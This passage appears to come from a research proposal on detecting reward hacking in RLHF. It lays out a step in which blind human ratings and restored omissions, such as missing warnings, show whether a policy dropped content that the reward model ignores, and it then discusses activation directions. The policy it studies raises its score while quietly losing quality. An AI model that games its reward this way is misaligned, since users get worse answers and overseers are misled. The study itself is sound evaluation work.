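5. Ask people to rate the answers without seeing the scores. Then have them restore whatever the later answers lack, such as a missing warning, and score the edited versions. If quality recovers while the score barely changes, the policy had lost something that the reward model ignores.

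The team should also recompute the spectrum for the trained policy's answers, because a direction that was sloppy at the start may have become stiff. If quality fell while the activations moved mainly along directions that were stiff throughout, this would suggest oversensitivity instead. The zero-gradient objection would hold in practice as well as in theory if there were no consistent drift along sloppy directions in runs that optimized only the score and had no tight limit on length.
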